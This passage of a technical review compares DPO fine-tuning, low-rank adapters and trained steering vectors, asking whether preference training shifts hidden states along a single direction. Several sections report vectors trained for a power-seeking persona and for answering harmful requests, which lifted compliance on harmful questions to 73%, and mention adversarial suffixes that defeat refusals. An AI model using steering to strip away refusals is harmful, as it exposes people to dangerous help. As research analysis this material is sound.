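The rank of the weight change also doesn't determine how parallel the shifts in hidden states are. Suppose two prompts give a weight matrix the inputs (10, 3) and (10, −3), and training changes the matrix by 0.01 times a 90-degree rotation, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a). Both singular values of this change are 0.01, so no direction dominates. But because the inputs share their larger component, the resulting shifts, (−0.03, 0.1) and (0.03, 0.1), are still mostly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.83.

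The outputs shift by (−0.03, 0.10) and (0.03, 0.10), and the mean shift is (0, 0.10). Each shift has a cosine with the mean of

0.10 / √(0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.958,

which is within the range that D-STEER reports. The shifts are nearly parallel because the inputs were, and a rotation preserves angles.

The same calculation works in 4,096 dimensions if the individual parts of the inputs average to zero. All 4,096 singular values are then equal, and the effective rank at a 95% threshold is 3,892. If the rotation turns 2,048 separate pairs of coordinates by 90 degrees, it changes only one weight in each row of the matrix. This update is extremely sparse and has full rank, yet the shifts have a cosine of 0.958 with their mean. So the results of Mukherjee and colleagues don't contradict those of Raina and colleagues, and parallel shifts are not evidence of a low-rank weight change.

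A low-rank change also does not guarantee that the shifts point the same way. A rank-one update takes the dot product of the input with one vector and multiplies a second vector by the result. If the first vector is (0, 1) in the example above, the dot products are 3 and −3, so the two outputs shift in opposite directions and the mean shift is zero.

### What low-rank adapters can show

Many developers run DPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank update. LoRA represents the update to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). A rank-one update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

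*LoRTA* (2024) used DPO to train rank-one adapters for Llama-2-7B on a public preference dataset, with β set to 0.1. Larger ranks did not improve results in its preference experiments. The paper compared two kinds of adapter, so it doesn't show whether training all the weights would have worked better.

A successful adapter shows that a low-rank update is enough for the measured result, but not that ordinary DPO would find such an update, because the developer set the low rank in advance. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, the leading direction dominated the updates more with LoRA than with full training. According to Altaf, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA also adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Similar test scores can therefore come from quite different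 changes to the weights.

The effects of low-rank updates also compound across layers. The rank-one adapters in LoRTA's LoRA baseline had about 524,000 parameters in total, the number needed to adapt two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. That makes 64 separate rank-one updates, each of which can shift hidden states along a different vector by an amount that depends on the update's input.

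Later layers can turn the same change in activations into different shifts for different prompts, as they can with a steering vector added at a middle layer. This is one way an adapter's effects can depend on context, as those of MetaSteer's DPO-trained adapters do.

No published study seems to compare LoRA with full DPO at several ranks on the same data. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training, and it is mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a study by Biderman and colleagues of supervised training on Llama-2-7B. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full training, and rank 256 matched it only for instruction tuning. Capturing 90% of the variance in the full updates required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank-one LoRA could match full training.

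A useful comparison for DPO would be to train the same model with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1, 8, 64 and 256, tuning the learning rate for each, and to measure hidden-state shifts as well as preference accuracy. If the rank-one adapters matched full DPO on accuracy but moved hidden states in other directions, their success would be weak evidence of what full DPO does inside the model.

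## Can one trained vector do the work of DPO?

Low-rank adapters limit how training can change the weights. A stricter experiment freezes every weight and uses the preference pairs to train a single steering vector. In Llama-2-7B that vector has 4,096 numbers, half as many as a rank-one update to one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. If the vector reproduces a DPO model's behaviour, one direction is enough to produce it, although DPO may have produced it another way.

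### A preference loss for one vector

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization). It adds the same vector v to the hidden states of one layer at every token position. The model without the vector serves as the reference model. For a response y, let

r(y, v) = log-probability of y with v added − log-probability of y without it.

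At each training step, BiPO sets d to +1 or −1 at random. The loss for a pair is then

loss = −log σ( d × β × [r(target response, dv) − r(opposite response, dv)] ).

With d = +1, this is the DPO loss with a vector in place of new weights. With d = −1, the model runs with v subtracted, and the loss falls when the opposite response becomes more likely relative to the target response. Training therefore makes the vector work in both directions, so a user can strengthen or weaken a behaviour by changing the multiplier.

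Training starts from v = 0, where the loss and hidden states are the same as at the start of DPO. The first gradient on v is the average, over training pairs, of DPO's gradients on that layer's hidden states, summed over token positions. If the gradients for two prompts are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), their average is (0, 1), so the larger component of each cancels. DPO can still use that component if it finds weight changes that affect the two prompts differently.

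Cao and colleagues trained vectors for personas such as power-seeking, for truthfulness and hallucination, and for compliance with harmful requests. They added these vectors at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 13 of a Mistral model. GPT-4 scored Llama's answers to questions about power on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without the power-seeking vector, 2.38 with it added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 45.4% and 45.9%.

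The trained vectors usually worked better than vectors from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference between a model's hidden states for opposite answers to the same question. Llama gave helpful answers to none of 100 harmful questions, either on its own or with the CAA vector added. With the BiPO vector, it gave helpful answers to 73%.

Cao and colleagues also trained a rank-8 adapter with DPO on the same model and power-seeking dataset. They report that the vector produced a much wider range of behaviour than the adapter. But they trained the vector for 20 passes through the data and the adapter for only two, which is about 3,200 steps against 320, given 642 examples in batches of four. They also tried to control the adapter's effect by rescaling and reversing it, and DPO, unlike BiPO, doesn't include those changes in training. The comparison shows that BiPO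 vectors are easier to adjust, but not that a vector can match a fully trained DPO model.

Vectors at other layers also changed the power-seeking score, though less than the one at layer 15. A vector that works at a given layer is therefore weak evidence that DPO makes its change there.

### How much the training objective matters

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the reference model. Some steering tasks call for responses that the original model would almost never write, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the log-ratios. When the vector is added, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where

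Δ = w × (log-probability of steered response / its length) − (log-probability of original response / its length).

Both log-probabilities come from the steered model. RePS uses the original model only to set the weight w, which is that model's log-probability for the original response minus its log-probability for the steered one, or 1 if that difference is less than 1. If the original model's log-probabilities are −20 and −60, w is 40. For responses of equal length, raising the steered response's log-probability by 1 then changes Δ 40 times as much as lowering the original response's by 1, so on such pairs RePS is close to plain imitation of the steered response.

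A second term trains the vector for suppression. RePS removes any positive component a hidden state has along v, rather than subtracting a fixed vector. The loss falls when the original response becomes more probable. The amount removed depends on the prompt, so this corresponds to the loose version of the single-direction claim.

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must include a given concept in its answers. For each concept, they trained a separate intervention on 72 pairs. A language model scored each answer on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores and ranges from 0 to 2. The adapters in the table have rank 4 and cover four layers, while each vector acts only at the layer shown.

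| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, BiPO | Vector, RePS | Adapter, BiPO | Adapter, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.49 | – | 1.23 | – | 0.95 |
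| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.55 | – | 1.27 | – | 0.98 |

The RePS vector beat prompting only in the smallest model, at layer 10. At the best layer tested in each of the three larger models, it scored 17% to 18% below prompting. (The two Gemma-3 models used a different set of concepts and wrote longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models.)

Adapters did better than vectors in the 2B model, but vectors led by 0.26 to 0.29 in the 9B model at layer 20 and in both Gemma-3 models. This is surprising, because an adapter can imitate a nearly constant offset if the hidden states share a large component. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search of training settings might have improved the adapters, and poorly chosen settings seem a more likely explanation than a real advantage for the vector.

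The BiPO columns are close to a controlled test of the single-direction account, since the vector and the adapter share a model, a dataset and a loss derived from DPO's. Their scores differ by at most 0.05. This is weak evidence that a single direction is enough, because both scores are very low, and two methods that hardly work would score about the same either way.

At layer 10 of the 2B model, changing the loss from BiPO to RePS nearly quadrupled the vector's score. Anyone who had tried only BiPO might have concluded that no single vector could do the task. The layer seems to matter too. In the 9B model, the RePS vector scored 0.89 at layer 20 and 0.62 at layer 31. Those two tests used different concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both sets, so the difference probably comes from the layer.

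Preference pairs may not be essential to the vector's success. Vectors that Wu and colleagues trained only to imitate the steered responses scored 1.22 in the 12B model and 1.23 in the 27B model, close to the RePS scores. This training did not involve comparing two responses, so its success has little bearing on DPO in particular.

### Strength and position

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other reasons why a vector can fail, one of which is its strength. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a vector of length 1 changes each by only about 1/64. Earlier methods often fixed the vector's multiplier at 1 during training, which gave ineffective vectors, and searched for a better multiplier afterwards. Bao and colleagues train the multiplier and the direction together. They derive that the multiplier's starting value and learning rate should both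 be proportional to the square root of the hidden state's width, while the direction's learning rate should shrink as the width grows.

The other is the choice of token positions. Bao and colleagues add their vector only to a few tokens of the prompt, and report that this works better on AxBench than adding it everywhere, provided they train the multiplier too. The positions where the model writes its answer receive no vector and change only because attention carries information from the altered prompt positions, so their shifts can vary with the context even though the vector is fixed. A successful prompt-only vector would therefore not support the claim that DPO shifts every hidden state by the same amount.

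### Vectors and DPO on the same behaviours

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with steering vectors for controlling emotions and personality traits. They trained DPO adapters with β = 0.1. They built the vectors from probe weights or differences between average hidden states, rather than training them with a preference loss, and added them at layers 16 and 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model expressed the intended emotion in open-ended answers and how often it chose that emotion from a list. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

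| Method | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| Vector, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

The stronger vector beat DPO by 17 percentage points on open-ended answers but scored 0.2 points lower on fluency. At a strength between 3 and 5, the vector would probably match DPO's open-ended score with slightly better fluency. Steering more strongly, with vectors at every layer, raised open-ended success to 92.4% but reduced fluency to 2.4.

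The vectors in the table came from the GoEmotions dataset, while the DPO adapters came from CARER. A supplementary experiment used CARER for the vector too. This vector scored 84.1% on open-ended answers, well above DPO, but only 2.0% on multiple choice, well below it. (A different language model judged these answers, though the two judges classified emotions similarly.) Testing only open-ended answers would therefore miss how far the vector falls short of DPO on multiple choice.

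The effects of personality steering also depended on the method. For extraversion, DPO worked well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well on responses to everyday situations and on writing style. Vectors in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two tests. If DPO and the vectors worked through the same internal change, their strengths and weaknesses should be more similar.

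DPO may have done poorly here because of how the researchers trained it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that its training was unstable and that further training steps had unpredictable effects. Better vectors than the ones they tested may also be possible. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues found that learned interventions generally balanced the intended effect against side effects better than those computed without optimisation. Their comparison includes RePS but not DPO fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the two compare.

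Judging adds further uncertainty. In *MetaSteer*, three language models scored outputs from several steering methods on Gemma-2-2B. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.83 for adapters trained with LoRA but only 0.33 for DPO. The paper suggests that DPO may express concepts more subtly. With agreement this low, a small difference in judged scores between DPO and a vector could depend on the choice of judge.

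### Fixed adapters with variable effects

*MetaSteer* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but replaces the vector with low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices in every layer. Two of these matrices compute a query and a key for each token position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key sets how much information the first position takes from the second. The other two matrices determine what information moves and how attention writes it to the residual stream.

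The adapters don't change after training, but their effect on the scores does. In the simplest case, with one attention head and no encoding of word order, the score between positions i and j changes by

zᵢ M zⱼᵀ / √d

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the normalised hidden states at the two positions (written as rows), d is their width, and M is a fixed matrix that combines the original weights with the adapters. The change depends on both tokens. Suppose it is 2 when the second token is "bomb" and 0 when it is any other word. If a position has been dividing its attention equally between "bomb" and one other token, the share that goes to "bomb" rises from 50% to e²/(e² + 1) = 88%. In a prompt about soup, nothing changes. The same weights shift one prompt's hidden states and leave the other's alone.

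Ordinary DPO trains these matrices too, along with the MLPs, so it can also produce shifts that depend on context. But an adapter could learn to make nearly the same change for every prompt if that were enough to lower the loss.

MetaSteer uses a single set of adapters for every concept, with a description of the concept as part of the input. On AxBench, it beat prompting in all six main models, for example by 1.51 to 1.05 in Gemma-2-2B. Its success with many concepts doesn't count against the single-direction account. One fixed vector couldn't make a model mention apple trees in one answer and telephone numbers in another, but the account requires only one direction for each trained behaviour. A fairer comparison would be with a separate, well-trained vector for each concept.

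The paper's geometric test does look at one concept at a time. The cosine between the mean displacement and the CAA vector was higher for changes of language or format than for changes in how an argument develops. The paper cautions that a low cosine doesn't rule out a different fixed direction. If the shift were (3, 4) for every prompt and the CAA vector were (1, 0), the cosine would be 0.6, even though one fixed vector would describe the shifts perfectly. CAA is also a weak standard, because the vectors that Cao and colleagues trained often outperformed it.

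A high cosine can also mislead. If two prompts produce shifts of (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the same CAA vector even though each shift is mostly perpendicular to that vector. The displacement may also include more than DPO's effect. The paper's formula, taken literally, subtracts the original model's state for the instruction alone from the adapted model's state for the instruction and the concept, so part of the difference comes from adding the concept to the input.

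### Refusing one request and answering its neighbour

Selective refusal is harder for a single vector than any persona, because the model must treat similar requests differently. A fixed vector at the last layer can't change which of two requests the model is more inclined to refuse. A vector in a middle layer can do more, because its effect passes through later layers that respond to the context.

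But if the vector acts through a single neuron that detects harmful requests, it has the same limit. The neuron might respond more to a question about killing a computer process than to a disguised request for a bomb recipe. The vector can't correct this, because it changes the neuron's input by the same amount for both requests. It would need another component that already separates the two. DPO could instead change the neuron's own weights so that the neuron separates them.

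BiPO's results on refusal don't test this. Cao and colleagues trained their vector on 320 harmful questions. Subtracting it while the model answered harmful questions with an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to defeat refusals, cut the share of successful attacks from 16% to 0%. A model that refused everything would get the same score, and neither the training data nor the test included harmless requests that could reveal such over-refusal. The weight edit by Abu Shairah and colleagues is better evidence for the single-direction account, since it strengthened refusal along one direction with little loss of compliance on harmless prompts. But their models already refused most harmful requests, so the edit may have relied on existing detectors of harmful content.

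The small transformer that Jain and colleagues trained would be a good place to look for a case where a single vector fails, because whether a task is safe depends on a combination of features. An experimenter could train a vector on the same data and test whether it makes the model decline unsafe tasks without also declining safe ones.

### A fair comparison

A direct test would start from one model and train it in three ways on the same pairs, with the same β and DPO's ordinary one-sided loss:

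- full DPO
- a fixed vector at one layer
- a vector with a gate, which sets the vector's strength for each token from the hidden state

The fixed vector tests the strict version of the single-direction claim and the gated one tests the loose version. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes a gated method called PSR, but it wasn't trained with the DPO loss. The experimenter would need to search over layers, learning rates and token positions for both vectors, and tune full DPO just as carefully.

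All three use the same loss, so their results on held-out pairs can be compared without a judge. If full DPO lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.40 and the fixed vector lowers it to 0.45, the vector achieves 83% of the improvement. As with the interpolation tests, the pairs should include both harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, with separate results for each.

If the fixed vector matches DPO, the next step is to compare it with the mean shift in hidden states that DPO produces at the same layer. A cosine near 1 would suggest that DPO moves hidden states along the direction already shown to be sufficient. A cosine near 0 would mean the two reach the same loss by changing hidden states differently. If the fixed vector does much worse than DPO even after a thorough search but the gated one doesn't, a single direction may still be enough, but the model also has to learn when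 to use it.
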